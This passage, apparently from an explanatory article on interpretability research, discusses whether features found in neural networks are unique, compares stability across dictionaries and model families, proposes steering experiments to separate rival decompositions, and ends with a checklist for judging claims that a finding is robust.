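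Sun and Toneva tested this on networks that check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. They wrote six algorithms for the task and built 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. Networks with different sorting-based algorithms scored 0.43 with each other on average, and 0.01 with networks whose algorithms were based on counting. On the two-name task, scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier findings that the two families use different circuits.

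The criterion is more useful here than the algorithm. Two dictionaries for one network describe the same activations, so there is no second set to compare. The similarity measure also ignores linear changes of coordinates, and many rival dictionaries differ by just such a change. Congruity can therefore support the claim that two models solve a task in the same way, but it can't show which directions are the units.

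### Should features be unique?

Researchers disagree about how much it matters when a claim about individual features fails in other dictionaries. Song and colleagues want the field to prioritize consistent features. When features change between training runs, researchers have to label them again each time, and circuits built from them are hard to reproduce. Song and colleagues accept using single-run features for exploration, but not as a basis for claims about safety or causes.

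Joshi and colleagues make the strongest argument for this side. A steering direction may work on every prompt tested and still fail on others, and researchers can't tell which ones from the successes alone. A uniqueness result comes with explicit assumptions, so researchers know what to check. For example, if positive sentiment and a certain topic always occur together in the data, a supposed sentiment feature may fail when the topic changes.

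*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) extends this concern to steering and editing, arguing that both are unstable when they are based on unstable explanations. It proposes choosing one library of concepts before training the language model and using it in every run. This makes explanations comparable, but they agree because the designers chose the concepts. It also doesn't help with networks already trained in the ordinary way.

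Williams and colleagues take the opposite view. They argue that biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which is the true decomposition of an animal, and that feature splitting is a problem only if one assumes that a network has a true decomposition. In their view, researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. Unstable individual features then matter less if the explanation holds at another level. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives examples in which the algorithm stays much the same across models while the components that carry it out change.

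The comparison with biology works best for descriptions at different levels. Two dictionaries of the same size that disagree about the number of French features are at the same level, so one can't explain the other the way cells explain an organ. Joshi and colleagues say that passing a practical test supports broader conclusions only if researchers can rule out explanations that would pass the test but fail elsewhere.

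Control is also an imperfect test of a finding. Barez and colleagues point out that even a correctly identified mechanism may not give reliable control, partly because other components can compensate when a researcher disables it. Disabling a component can also make it seem more important than it is. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on zebra finches in which briefly silencing a brain region stopped the birds' song, while permanently damaging it stopped the song only temporarily. The brief silencing had also disturbed other circuits.

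*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts that people may want different explanations for different purposes. But once they have fixed the questions, the permitted forms of explanation and the measure of error, it is a matter of fact which explanations do best. If several do equally well, researchers should report them all instead of picking one. Someone who believes in a single true decomposition can accept this too, because no one can claim to have found it until the evidence singles it out.

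### Adding causal tests until the rivals separate

After listing rival decompositions, researchers can look for an experiment in which they predict different results. Joshi and colleagues compare this to telling apart two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. The filings look the same and weigh the same, but a magnet reveals the difference.

In the French example, suppose the first dictionary's two features seem to stand for French vocabulary and French grammar, while Search 1 has two features that each mix the two. Both describe nearly the same plane. If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 in that plane, a researcher could push the activation by a small amount α at many different angles θ:

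$$h' = h + \alpha(\cos\theta\; q_1 + \sin\theta\; q_2)$$

For small pushes, the effect on any measured output, such as the preference for a French word over its English equivalent, is roughly

$$\alpha(a\cos\theta + b\sin\theta)$$

with *a* and *b* estimated from the experiment. This curve peaks at one angle, the direction in the plane that affects the output most. A later layer that reads only the vocabulary feature would ignore any push at right angles to it. The first dictionary therefore predicts that vocabulary outputs peak at one shared angle and grammar outputs at another, and its directions fix both angles. If the peaks fall there, the first dictionary has support that reconstruction could not provide. If they are scattered over many angles, the plane probably has no preferred pair of directions, and the claim should stay at the level of the plane.

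New tests add to the evidence only if researchers keep the earlier ones. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that when questions are dropped, the number of explanations that answer all the remaining questions perfectly stays the same or grows. Even with more interventions, several explanations may remain, because a network can contain several mechanisms that are each enough to produce the same behaviour.

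*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of groups of neurons that seemed to drive answers to two-step questions, using pre-trained language models from three families. It found that more than one subset could be sufficient, and that this was more common when the model's confidence in its answer was low. In such cases, the rival explanations may all be true, but it is wrong to call any one of them *the* mechanism.

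### A checklist for published claims

A reader can put these questions to any paper that calls a finding robust:

- **Which claim did the researchers test?** Agreement on a subspace or an effect doesn't support a claim about one direction or the number of features.
- **Did they fix the rule for finding the feature in advance?** If they chose the matching features by reading descriptions, they may have found what they expected.
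- **Were the alternatives equally good on the relevant inputs?** A good average can hide a poor fit on French text.
- **Were the alternatives really different near the feature in question?** Ordinary reruns are a weak test if training favours one solution.
- **Had the search found known alternatives in synthetic data?** If not, its failure to find any in a real network means little.
- **What constraints did all the methods share?** At least one alternative should drop the constraint most likely to have produced the finding.
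- **How many independent runs were there?** Zero matches in ten runs still allows a true rate of 26%.
- **Did they pool objects of different sizes?** Look for results within each size.
- **Does the finding also appear in random networks?** If it is just as strong there, training did not produce it.
- **Did any intervention test a prediction on which the rivals differ?** Both may predict that removing the French plane harms French.
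- **Did they report the alternatives in which the claim failed?** Ten successes mean much less if the researchers tried fifty dictionaries.
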